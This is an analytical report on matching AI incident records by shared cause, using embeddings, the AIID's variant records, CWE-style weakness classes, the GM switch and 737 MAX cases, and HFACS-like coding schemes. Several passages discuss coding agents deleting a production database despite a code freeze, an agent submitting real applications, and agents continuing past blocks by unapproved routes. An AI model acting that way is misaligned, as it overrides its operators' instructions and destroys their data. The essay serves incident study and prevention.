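Incident reports tend to describe the symptom first. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose cloud service failures from incident reports, notes that descriptions of causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible consequence and B is the root cause. The summary given to the model usually mentions A, and models tend to repeat A and miss B. In one case, file uploads failed because of a configuration change in the system that distributes traffic between servers. The model correctly identified file uploads as the affected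 part but gave the cause as a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. Automatic scoring by word overlap can still give such an answer credit because it shares phrases like "file upload" with the correct one. An embedding of the same summary would presumably also reflect A more than B.

In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) tested whether write-ups of similar past failures help an AI agent repair new ones. The agent looked after a system running on Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. They introduced a fault and scored the agent from 0 to 1 on whether it noticed the fault, named the cause, fixed it and avoided new damage. In half the runs, the agent first received the past write-ups with the closest embeddings. In the other half, random numbers replaced the embeddings, so no write-ups passed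 the similarity cutoff and the agent received none.

The largest experiment had 360 runs, covering three faults and three limits on how many of the nearest write-ups the search could draw on. The table shows how much the agent's average score changed when it had the write-ups.

| Fault | Nearest 5 | Nearest 15 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required key missing from stored credentials | +0.094 | +0.083 | +0.109 |
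| Health check that always fails | −0.084 | −0.020 | +0.076 |
| Program allowed too little processor time | −0.041 | −0.005 | −0.068 |

Only the three results for the missing key were statistically significant. Most of the closest write-ups for the missing key described the same fault, but most of those for the processor fault described programs that had run out of memory. Write-ups of processor and memory faults shared words such as "limit", "container" and "resource". The agent tended to try the memory fix for the processor fault, although raising a memory limit doesn't give a program more processor time.

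It is unclear how much harm the wrong matches did. For the processor fault, the estimated effect was +0.091 in a comparison with 20 runs per group and −0.031 in a later one with 40, and neither was significant. The experiment also covered only one agent, one system and three of about 24 categories of cause. The results are better evidence that embeddings can retrieve the wrong mechanism than that wrong matches make an agent perform worse.

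Odmark and colleagues had filed both the processor and the memory faults under one cause, an incorrect resource limit. Under the fix test, this grouping is correct if the fix is an automatic check on every limit before a program starts, but not if the fix is to raise one particular limit. A coarse cause label would have grouped the two faults just as the embedding did.

In *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same sequence of 200 incidents on four applications, with one or more deliberate faults in each. An agent without memory of earlier incidents solved 62.7% and diagnosed 72.3% correctly. An agent that also received the five past incidents with the most similar summaries, found by embedding search, solved 59.4% and diagnosed 65.3% correctly. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to incidents with similar symptoms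 outranking incidents with the same root cause. The difference in solved incidents is only about seven in 200, which could easily be chance, so the result mainly shows that the search didn't help.

The agents' system had built up a library of playbooks, each giving general instructions for recognising and repairing one kind of fault. Li and colleagues then tested retrieval separately, comparing three ways of finding the right playbook. They used 30 new incidents that repeated known faults and 30 with faults that no playbook covered.

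| Method | Precision | Recall | Uncovered incidents with a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity, top five | 0.08 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Language model that inspects the system and reads the playbooks | 0.53 | 0.77 | 17% |
| Small programs that check the system's state | 0.48 | 0.73 | 30% |

Part of the embedding search's poor precision comes from the set-up. The search suggested five playbooks for each of 30 incidents, and about 12 of those 150 suggestions were right. A recall of 0.40 then implies about 30 right answers in total, or one per incident, so even a perfect search that always returned five playbooks would have had a precision of only 0.20. The playbooks were also written in general terms, while the incident descriptions gave specific symptoms, so matching pairs had little text in common. The low recall is harder to explain this way. The search missed 60% of the right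 playbooks even with five suggestions per incident, and for faults that no playbook covered, it returned five wrong ones every time.

The other two methods did better because they used evidence from the running system as well as text. Even they were wrong about half the time, since one symptom can have many causes. Li and colleagues leave the agent to test each suggestion, and *Diviner* likewise treats every past incident its search returns as a hypothesis to check against live data. This checking matters because a wrong match can be worse than none. In the 200-incident sequence, one agent that chose relevant past incidents by reading all the summaries itself solved only 31.8%. Once an early match looked relevant, it tended to keep pursuing that explanation even after the evidence began to favor another. A human investigator with a list of "similar incidents" could easily make the same mistake.

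The exact figures won't apply to AI incidents. Both studies dealt with a narrow range of technical faults described in much the same vocabulary, which makes different causes hard to tell apart by text. An AI incident collection also contains deepfakes, car crashes and wrongful arrests, which an embedding separates easily. But incidents on the same subject, such as A, C and E, are harder to separate because their vocabulary is nearly as uniform as in the two studies. The operations write-ups also came from agents that had investigated and often repaired the fault, whereas a news story about a deleted database may contain nothing about the cause. Text matching therefore probably does no better at finding shared causes among AI incidents of one type, and may do worse. Testing this would require pairs of incidents that investigators had already confirmed to have the same cause, and neither Broce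 and colleagues nor Russo and colleagues ran such a test.

### Rewriting records before comparing them

An embedding reflects whatever is in the text, so one remedy is to change the text. Zhang and colleagues do this to some extent by searching with extracted facts, which leaves out background detail.

Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors the AIID, goes further and removes any description of the failure from the record. Its customers keep inventories of the AI systems they use and want to know which past incidents are relevant to each. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) explains why searching by vendor or product name works badly. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, most of them irrelevant to any one customer, and a relevant incident may involve a different model. Comparing the original texts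 also works badly, because incident reports describe what went wrong and inventories describe what a system is for.

Trustible has a language model rewrite incidents and inventory entries in the same form. For each incident, the model writes a short statement of the system's intended use, as someone might have written it before the system went live. For each inventory entry, it keeps the purpose and drops details such as data handling and review status. The software then embeds and compares the statements. The method is based on a search technique called Hypothetical Document Embeddings, which turns a question into a plausible answer before searching, because answers resemble other answers more than they resemble questions. A company can therefore find an incident in which a code-completion tool produced unlicensed code, even if the company uses a different product for the same job.

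Putting both sides in the same form addresses one of the problems in Li and colleagues' test, where specific symptoms had to match general instructions. But Kornilova, who works at Trustible, and two co-authors give no accuracy figures. They warn that the language model may misstate a system's purpose, and that finding no match doesn't mean a use is safe, because the AIID mostly contains incidents that attracted media or academic attention.

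This method matches reports by the purpose of the systems involved. The systems in A, C and E all had roughly the same intended use, helping people write and run software, so their statements would be close together, and the attack would be as close to A as the other deletion is. That grouping is useful to a company about to adopt a coding agent, since it should prepare for both kinds of event. But the rewriting removes everything about how the systems failed, so the method can't help someone find a shared cause. D would end up among tools for filling in forms, even if its model went wrong for the same reason as the agent on Replit.

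The same technique could match reports by cause if the language model rewrote each record as a statement of what failed and why. It would still depend on the reports containing that information. If the only story about C doesn't mention what the agent encountered before it deleted the database, the model can only leave that part blank or guess.

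## Tracking repeat events through variants, weakness classes and shared components

A text search starts over with each new report. Record keepers can also save what they learn about a failure, so that they can file later cases under an existing heading, such as a known incident, type of flaw or component. A repeat filed under the wrong heading can go unnoticed for years.

### Incidents, issues and variants

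By November 2022 the AIID held more than 300 incidents. Its editors had a growing backlog of reports about dangers that had not yet harmed anyone, and some AI systems failed in the same way too often for anyone to have time to write up each case. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a new type of record for each problem.

An issue is an expected or suspected harm that has not yet happened or come to light. In one example from McGregor and colleagues, slight changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software, but nobody had yet exploited this weakness. In a harder example, Israeli security forces used facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. The editors had at least nine reports about the system but knew of no Palestinian whom it had misidentified. Without the new type of record, they would have had to reject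 the reports or decide that the system's existence was itself a harm. Filed as an issue, the reports stay in the database and can support an incident later.

Editors can record a repeat of an earlier incident as a variant of it. For example, if the checkpoint system misidentifies one person and later misidentifies another for the same technical reason, the second event can be a variant of the first. The 2022 definition requires the same causative factors, similar harms and the same AI system.

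A variant takes much less work to record than a full incident. Its identifier adds a variant number to the incident's number, so AIID:101.3 would be variant 3 of the AIID's incident 101. McGregor and colleagues also planned to store the inputs that had led to harm, starting with harmful generated text. Developers could turn a large set of these inputs into a safety test. They could also use the inputs to help find shared causes, by running all of them on a repaired system to see whether a single repair had stopped every failure.

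Editors seem to have made little use of variants since then. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) still describes them as something the AIID had proposed. Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide for editors keeps variants, but neither work gives a count of them, and the guide's rules allow them in few cases. Under those rules, editors should usually choose the looser "related incident" link if they don't know which system was involved in either event, or if the mechanisms differ substantially. News stories often leave both points unclear. Editors may also create a separate incident if a variant would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved. The guide is more permissive than the 2022 paper in one respect, because the causes now need only be "substantially similar".

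None of the five reports in the running example describes a variant of another. C involved a different coding agent from A, and D involved a different product and a different harm. A variant of A would be the same agent on Replit deleting another customer's database during another freeze, which is about the easiest kind of repeat to recognise.

Variants also cannot link failures that two products inherit from the same model. The AIID treats the model, tools, interface and workflow together as one system. A legal assistant and a coding agent built on the same model are therefore two systems, and their failures cannot be variants of each other even if the model caused both.

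### Hard cases for editors

Many harms don't divide neatly into events. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against thousands of families. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because families fell into severe financial trouble and many children went into foster care. The AIID records the whole scandal as one incident, but an editor could also have argued for one incident per family.

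Disinformation campaigns raise a similar problem because they run for a long time and keep changing. The AIID has an entry for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and another for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Atherton and McGregor allow a campaign and one event within it to have separate entries if the event has, for example, its own date, victim or consequences. Separate entries help people who search the database, but anyone who adds up the entries may count the same event twice.

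Other systems harm many people separately. A translation program with a gender bias may make the same mistake for many users, few of whom will report it. With cars, it can be hard to tell whether incidents share a fault. The AIID has an entry for a Tesla that allegedly braked without warning in a tunnel and caused a pile-up, and another for Tesla's Autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. These look like different faults, but Paeth and colleagues found that crash reports often lack the technical details needed to tell one fault from another. Investigators then group the crashes together, as US regulators did when they opened an inquiry into more than a dozen fatal accidents involving Autopilot.

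Some harms have no identifiable victim. YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's legitimacy. The AIID lists this as an incident on the view that it harmed society, although it is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed.

During a long incident, the developer may replace the model or add safeguards while the harm continues, so the early and late parts of the incident can have different causes. An analyst who wants to link incidents by cause would first have to divide the record by system version.

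### How the counting rule changes the total

When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two largest news-based collections, the AIID had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's AIM had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. The two collections probably draw on much the same sources, so most of this gap reflects how they collect the news and divide it into entries.

The effect is clearer for a single type of failure, such as the harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm that Mengesha and colleagues counted among US users.

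| What counts as one | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entry | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| Individual case in AIM, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching AIID entry | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harm described in the AIID entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | at least 5,000 times |
| Conversation, estimated from usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Both AIM rows come from the same entries. Merging duplicates and removing stories about the problem in general reduced the count from 77 to 3. Of the twelve AIID entries, six concerned individuals, three were safety tests in which a chatbot gave a bad answer, and three summarised many cases. Two of those summaries account for nearly all the harms in the 2025 figure. One of the two relied on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

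Someone could use this table to argue, without making an arithmetic mistake, that the failure had grown by 70% or by a factor of several thousand. The AIID's harm figures are the least useful for judging growth, because they depend on whether somebody happened to publish a large estimate that year.

The 20 visa applications in report D could likewise count as one episode, as two because they occurred in May and August, or as 20. Counting them as one would hide the failure's return after three months, while counting them as 20 could make one fault in one test look like the most common agent failure of the year. Giving each application its own dated entry under a shared parent, as the variant numbers allow, would be better because analysts could then count them in any of these ways and state which they chose.

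Totals can change without any new incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two entries for the same company, or settling on one name for it, alters that company's counts. Anyone tracking growth over time therefore needs to compare copies of the database made under the same rules, or recount the old records under the new rules.

### Single flaws and classes of weakness

The AIID took the distinction between incidents and issues partly from computer security, where the best-known list of flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE, a US non-profit, has run it since 1999. Each entry gives a number to one flaw in particular products, so that people discussing it know they mean the same flaw. The entry for Report E, CVE-2025-8217, covers the code that an outsider planted in version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor. Because the entry names the version,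 a company can check whether any of its programmers had it installed.

MITRE also runs a list of the kinds of mistake that produce these flaws, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Number 89 is SQL injection, named after SQL, a language for giving commands to databases. A careless program might paste whatever a user types into a search box into a command, which lets the user type a command instead of a search term and perhaps delete the data. Thousands of CVE entries point to CWE-89. Many of the products share no code, supplier or customer, but they all contain this mistake, and keeping what the user types separate from the command fixes it in all of them.

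A CWE entry describes a mistake, how programmers come to make it, its usual consequences, ways to detect and prevent it, and some real flaws it caused. Entries are arranged in a hierarchy. SQL injection, for example, belongs to a broader class of injection flaws, which also includes pasting a user's text into an operating system command. An analyst who can't tell exactly which mistake caused a flaw can link it to the broader class and narrow the link later. This would be a practical way to record how far back in the causal chain a shared cause lies.

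None of the AIID's three record types does this job. An issue comes closest, since it can describe a weakness before anyone suffers harm, but it does not collect the incidents that the weakness later causes. An entry for a class of AI failures might look like this, using the hypothesis about D and the Replit deletion:

| Field | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Weakness | An agent that meets a block carries on by a route nobody approved |
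| Conditions | No permitted way to finish the task; permission to do more than the task needs |
| How to reproduce it | Tests in which the right response is to stop and report |
| Fixes | Training on such tests; human approval before serious actions, with results for each model |
| Confirmed cases | None |
| Suspected cases | A and D; C if logs show that the agent met a block |
| Easily confused with | Attacks such as E; mistakes about what the agent had permission to do |
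| Possible subclasses | Ignoring a prohibition; working around a fault |

The rows for confirmed and suspected cases matter most. A programmer can usually find the line of code that makes SQL injection possible, but nobody can identify the part of a language model that made it ignore a code freeze, so the class has to be based on behaviour and experiments. Two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour could easily end up in one class. The entry therefore needs to record the evidence for each case, and its editors have to be willing to split the class if a fix works for only some of the cases.

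CWE already has a few entries about AI, including one for prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads. These entries mainly concern how the software around a model handles its inputs and outputs, which is close to ordinary security work. A model's tendency to take reckless shortcuts would be much harder to describe this way.

### The General Motors ignition switch

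People can also link failures by the part that failed. They can miss these links even though manufacturers know which parts they fitted. The US safety regulator failed for more than a decade to recognise a fault in a General Motors (GM) ignition switch.

The switch turned too easily. If a driver's knee bumped the key, or a heavy key ring pulled on it, the switch could slip from "run" to "accessory" or "off" while the car was moving. That shut off the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM began recalling cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million in the United States over the problem. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), GM's compensation fund had by then approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries.

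GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the company had taken so long. His report, which GM published in June 2014, explains that an engineer had approved the switch in 2002 although it took less force to turn than GM's specification required. Drivers soon complained that their cars stalled. Staff at GM treated this as an inconvenience because a driver could still steer and brake a stalled car. They did not realise that the switch also cut the power to the air bags. For years, nobody at GM connected the complaints about stalling with those about crashes in which air bags had failed to inflate.

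The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had the same problem. Carmakers must regularly send it data on possible defects, sorted into 24 broad codes, although an average car has more than 15,000 components. NHTSA gave carmakers no detailed guidance on which code to choose. Its contractors coded the complaints that drivers sent directly. Several early reports about the switch were filed under different headings.

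| Received or submitted | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine cut out three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| March 2005 | A Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway when the driver's knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007 | GM sent dealers a bulletin about keys turning by accident | Steering |
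| May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice's ignition turned off several times when the driver's knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| June 2007 | A Cobalt crashed into trees, killing at least one person, and its air bags did not inflate | None of the listed parts |

Sorting by code would have made the five events look unrelated. A text search for "knee" and "key" would probably have linked the three stalls that drivers reported, but not the fatal crash, because drivers who report a stall have no reason to mention air bags.

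A Wisconsin state trooper investigating the fatal crash made that connection in February 2007. The trooper saw that the switch had apparently been in the accessory position when the car hit the trees, then searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off while moving. Three of them mentioned a knee or leg touching the ignition or key chain. The trooper's report identified the switch as the likely reason the air bags had failed. GM sent this report to NHTSA in June 2007, almost seven years before the recall.

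Two NHTSA employees reviewed the documents and missed the connection. One of them noted that the car's data recorder showed the accessory position, but concluded that the air bags had failed because of the long delay between the first and final impacts. NHTSA's crash investigators had also suggested the switch as a possible cause, in a report they gave the defects office in April 2007. The office told the auditors that its staff never reviewed the report.

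In September 2007 an NHTSA employee proposed an investigation into air bags that failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 4 deaths and 11 injuries. The proposal did not mention the ignition switch as a possible cause. A panel rejected it in November without recording a reason. Staff later told the Office of Inspector General that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. One investigator had also calculated that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars. The panel asked for continued monitoring, but the employee doing it left in 2008 and nobody took over.

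By then, GM had made the fault harder to find. Valukas found that the engineer who had approved the switch also approved a better one in April 2006, with a stronger spring and a longer plunger, but did not give it a new part number. GM started fitting it in cars from the 2007 model year, so older and newer cars had different switches with the same part number.

GM's investigators later noticed that the air bag failures were concentrated in older cars. In 2012 they measured switches in scrapyard cars and found that most of those from before the 2008 model year turned too easily, while later ones did not. This should have led them to the change in the switch, but their records showed no change, and the engineer told them there had been none that mattered. An expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a 2005 Cobalt proved otherwise by comparing its switch with a new replacement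 from a dealer. The two switches had the same part number but different parts inside. GM's lawyers knew of this finding by the spring of 2013, but GM did not issue the recall until the following February.

The unchanged part number probably misled the regulator too. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 car models with possible air bag problems and treated all Cobalts from 2005 to 2010 as one model, which ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths. That group included many cars with the better switch, so the older cars were presumably doing even worse than the ranking suggested. GM also had to recall the newer cars, because dealers might have repaired some of them with leftover old switches and nobody could tell from the part number which ones.

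NHTSA also had problems that better links would not have solved. In 2014 a single employee did the first check of about 330 complaints a day, spending a few seconds on each and setting about 90% aside. After GM switched to a newer word-processing format in 2012, NHTSA's software for analysing field reports could not read most of GM's files, and nobody noticed until after the recall. The trooper's conclusion was also easier to reach with a wrecked car at hand than from a database entry. Still, NHTSA had received the correct explanation in writing, and it had no record for the switch fault that anyone could link the explanation to.

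### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities linked two crashes much faster, though still too late. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 on board. Both planes had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the plane pointing too steeply upward. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

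China grounded the model the day after the second crash, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so two days after that. By then satellite tracking had shown that the two planes had flown in similarly erratic ways, and wreckage from the second had shown that its tail was set to push the nose down. The FAA's order cited the possibility of a shared cause, which had not yet been proven.

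In December 2018, FAA staff calculated that if MCAS stayed as it was, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault and expected Boeing to change the software, so it let the planes keep flying. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. By then the FAA had identified the dangerous component, but it had no rule for how much risk to accept while waiting for the repair.

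The two sensors failed for different reasons. Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop miscalibrated the one on the Lion Air plane. Investigators disagree about the Ethiopian one, but the US accident investigation board thinks a bird or some other object probably hit it. Better sensor repairs might have prevented the first crash but not the second. Boeing's eventual change, which makes MCAS compare two sensors and limits how often and how strongly it acts, would have made both crashes much less likely. The crashes therefore share a cause under the fix test.

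### Shared components in AI

AI products share parts too, though some of these parts are much harder for outsiders to see than a switch.

| Shared component | How one fault could spread | Who can usually see the link |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Companies build different products on one model | The developer, and each company for its own product |
| Model version | An update changes behaviour in every product that uses it | The developer |
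| Training environment | A developer trains several models on the same flawed tasks | The developer |
| Tool | Agents with different models use a program that deletes data without asking | The tool's maker and its users |
| Test supplier | One firm makes the same set-up error in several tests, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises | The supplier and its client |

The AIID can record some of these links. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to name the product or model involved in each new incident and to add a general class, such as "AI coding assistants". Editors must not guess the developer if the sources don't identify it. This rule is sensible for accuracy, but a search for a base model will miss incidents in products whose makers don't disclose which model they use. Older entries may also lack the field, because editors don't have to research it when they update an entry for another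 reason. If the agent on Replit turned out to have run on a model from the same family as the one in D, for example, the case for examining the two together would be stronger.

Even a record that names the model may not identify the version, because developers often update a model without changing its name, much as GM improved its switch without changing the part number. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, updated it under the same name in October, and published figures on how each version responded in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesirable answers about 20% of the time in August and September, and about 8% from October.

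An analyst who grouped all the "GPT-5" incidents would repeat NHTSA's mistake with the Cobalts, mixing a worse version with a better one and underestimating how bad the worse one was. If an update introduces a new fault, months of good performance under the old version will also make the first few failures look like rare exceptions. OpenAI announced the October change, so an analyst could separate the incidents by date. But if a developer updates a model without announcing it, an outsider may see only that failures have become more or less common, and would have no reason to suspect that the model changed, rather than how people use it or how much the press covers it.

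Dates are an imperfect substitute for version numbers. A developer may release an update to some users before others, so two people who use the same product on the same day can get different models. The European Commission's draft form for serious incidents asks for software versions, as Sidhu and colleagues note, but most AI incident reports are news stories, and reporters rarely have this information. Old versions are also harder to examine than old car parts. GM's investigators could find a 2005 switch in a scrapyard and measure it, but when a developer retires a model that runs only on its own computers, everyone else may lose access to it that day.

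A shared component is a reason to look for a shared cause, but it doesn't prove there is one. Between 2003 and February 2014, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints about the cars covered by the GM recall, but each complaint could have been about any part of the car, such as the paint or the gearbox. Incidents that involve the same popular AI model can also have different causes, and the Tesla examples show that one system can have several faults.

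Analysts can check a suspected component by comparing how often the failure occurs in products that have it and in otherwise similar products that don't, which is roughly what GM's investigators did with cars from different years. They can also recreate the situation with only that component replaced, which is usually easier with software than with cars. If a coding agent still deletes the database after its model is replaced, the cause is probably in the instructions, the tools or the permissions.

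The model is therefore not always the best component to link by. If the agents in A and C ran on unrelated models but used the same kind of database tool, which let them delete live data without confirmation, a record that listed only the models would not show this shared cause.

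## Coding the causes of an incident

Causal-factor coding adds labels for causes to each incident's record. If the records for A and C both had the label "tool deletes live data without confirmation", a simple search would link the two incidents. A coder, either a person or a language model, reads the reports on an incident and chooses labels from a codebook, which lists the permitted labels with definitions and rules for borderline cases. A careful coder also notes the passage that supports each label and how confident they are in it. For the Replit deletion, one label might be "agent acted against an instruction", marked as high confidence, with the sentence about the code freeze as evidence.

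Coding makes shared causes easier to search for, but coders must first do the hard work of reading the reports. Two incidents with the same cause will match only if coders can identify that cause from both reports and give it the same label each time.

### Aviation's four levels

Human error plays a part in 70–80% of aviation accidents, but most accident databases long used categories that were not based on a theory of error, which made recurring errors hard to identify. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) sets out a codebook, HFACS, to fix this. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it from more than 300 US naval accidents and from the psychologist James Reason's model, in which failures by managers and organisations lie dormant until a crew's mistake exposes them.

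HFACS has 17 categories on four levels. Unsafe acts are the crew's mistakes and rule violations. Preconditions are the state the crew was in, such as tiredness or poor coordination. Unsafe supervision covers failures by managers, such as scheduling an unsuitable crew or leaving a known problem uncorrected. Organisational influences include budgets, policies and working culture.

In January 1982 an airliner took off from Washington, DC, in icy conditions with too little thrust, stalled and fell into the Potomac River. The first officer had said that the engine instruments did not look normal, and the captain had repeatedly dismissed the warning. A coder might label the crash like this:

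| Level | Label | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe act | Decision error | The captain continued the take-off with too little thrust | Known |
| Precondition | Crew resource mismanagement | The captain dismissed the first officer's warnings | Known |
| Supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | The airline may have paired a domineering captain with a much more junior first officer | Potential |
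| Organisation | Resource management | Investigators identified problems with training and staffing | Potential |

HFACS itself has no confidence marks. They are useful here because Shappell and Wiegmann only suggest that the pairing was at fault and acknowledge that the accident report did not specifically address it.

Ten years earlier, an airliner had crashed in the Florida Everglades at night. The crew was busy with a burnt-out indicator light, and nobody noticed that the plane had stopped holding its altitude. The two crashes look different, but "crew resource mismanagement" fits both because each crew failed to work together.

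The obvious fix for both is to train crews to share out tasks and listen to each other, and the industry spent heavily on such training. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001), in *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, coded 119 US airline accidents from 1990 to 1996 in which the crew played a part. Poor crew coordination contributed to 29% of them, and its share and rate stayed roughly level over the seven years. Wiegmann and Shappell suspect that the training relied too much on single case studies and classroom exercises. The label may also be too broad. A captain who ignores a warning and a crew that all stares at one light may need different training. If so, the two crashes have different causes under the fix test, even though they have the same label.

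### Do coders agree?

An aviation psychologist and a commercial pilot separately coded the 319 causal factors in those 119 accidents and reached a kappa of 0.71. Earlier studies of military accidents had sometimes found almost complete agreement, perhaps because the coders had much more detailed records.

Official investigators had already listed the causes of each plane crash, and the two coders only sorted them into categories. Researchers have usually tested HFACS this way, according to a letter to the editor from the reviewers of this research. The kappa of 0.71 is therefore little guide to whether two people who read the same evidence would identify the same causes. Coders of AI incidents usually have to identify the causes themselves.

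Even for sorting causes into categories, the results vary. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell) reviewed 14 papers and found acceptable agreement in most of them. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) also judged the method reliable, after 125 safety professionals from training workshops had sorted 95 causal factors. In *Coding Human Factors Observations in Surgery* (Cohen, Wiegmann and colleagues), three trained analysts who used HFACS on heart operations reached kappas of about 0.64. The two creators of HFACS co-wrote all three papers. But *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* found that, in a small military air traffic control organisation, both the controllers and the human-factors specialists showed low agreement on the individual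 categories. AI incident collections have small staffs and thin reports, so they may well do no better.

### Schemes for AI incidents

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents Goals, Methods and Failures, a coding scheme designed for the AIID. Coders label the system's goal (such as translation), its method (such as a particular type of neural network) and the technical causes of its failure (such as "distributional bias", meaning skewed training data). They attach each label to passages in the reports, explain their reasoning in comments, and mark the label "known" or "potential". The scheme could link an offensive chatbot with an unfair hiring tool if both had learned from skewed data.

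If the cause isn't clear from the reports, coders look up earlier incidents whose systems had the same goal and similar methods, and use those incidents' labels as a guide. This is a sensible way to guess, but it can create false links. An incident may get a cause label because a similar-looking incident already has it, and a later search would then return the pair as if someone had found the same cause twice. Searches for shared causes should leave out labels borrowed this way.

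Pittaras and McGregor first applied the scheme to 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They assigned each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes. The labels were 49% known and 51% potential. These percentages appear to include the labels for goals, which are nearly always known, so most of the labels for causes were probably educated guesses.

The causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository is much simpler. For each risk, coders record whether a human or an AI caused it, whether this was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Each question also has an "other" option, which makes 27 combinations. If the AIID's 1,460 incidents were spread evenly, each combination would contain about 54. Most incidents happen after deployment, so some combinations must contain far more. Matching codes are therefore very weak evidence of a shared cause, but a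 mismatch is more useful because it would separate E, in which a person acted on purpose, from the other reports.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, drew on HFACS to design a scheme for agents, with three groups of factors:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
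- Contextual factors belong to the situation, such as an ambiguous task, a broken or overpowered tool, or a webpage with false information.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, to understand it, to decide well or to carry out the decision. Ezell and colleagues use these terms for observable behaviour, and don't assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

The scheme can distinguish incidents that a coarser one would group together. In an example that Ezell and colleagues take from earlier work, two self-driving cars of the same kind crash, one after unexpected braking and the other after misreading a stop sign. A coarser scheme might put both under "distribution shift", meaning conditions unlike those in the training data. Ezell and colleagues would record the first as a failure to detect the braking and the second as a failure to understand the sign.

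The Agent Incident Registry (AIR), by Kumar and colleagues, has separate fields for who acted, what triggered the event and what safeguards were in place. The agent acted in 380 of its 487 records, the AI was the target in 69, and a person acted on what the AI had produced in 36. The trigger field has eight options, including a malicious component, misuse and an agent acting with no adversary involved. AIR records actual harm in another field, so a researcher's demonstration can have the same mechanism as a real disaster without being counted as one.

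Harm schemes classify an incident's effects, not its causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Coders record whether the harm is an observable injury, loss or damage or something less tangible, and whether it has happened or still might. They then sort it into categories such as physical health, financial loss and human rights. These codes help a regulator who wants to know how many people lost money, but not someone looking for incidents with a shared cause.

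### The five reports under two schemes

The table codes the reports by harm, using a ten-category scale based on CSET's, and by cause, using AIR's three fields. The labels are illustrative and do not come from AIR.

| Report | Harm | Who acted | Trigger | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Damage to property | Agent | No adversary | Code freeze and instructions; the agent ignored them |
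| C | Damage to property | Agent | No adversary | Unknown |
| D | None of the ten | Agent | No adversary | Unknown |
| E | Damage to property (potential) | AI was the target | Malicious component | Unknown |

The harm labels link A, C and E and leave out D. The labels for who acted and the trigger link A, C and D and leave out E.

This second grouping still only lists candidates. AIR has 82 records in which an agent acted and there was no adversary, which form 3,321 pairs, and most of these presumably have different causes. The scheme by Ezell and colleagues would narrow them down, but it would also separate A from D on context, since one agent had an instruction not to act and the other had a page that failed to load. Whether A and D match on cognitive errors depends on whether the model in D identified the form as real. If it did and submitted the form anyway, it made a bad decision, as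 the agent on Replit seems to have done. If it mistook the form for another practice copy, it misunderstood its situation. A coder who has only the published account should mark both labels as potential.

Linking E to A and C by what the tools were allowed to do would need another field. AIR has a field for access to tools, but its value is unknown in all 487 records.

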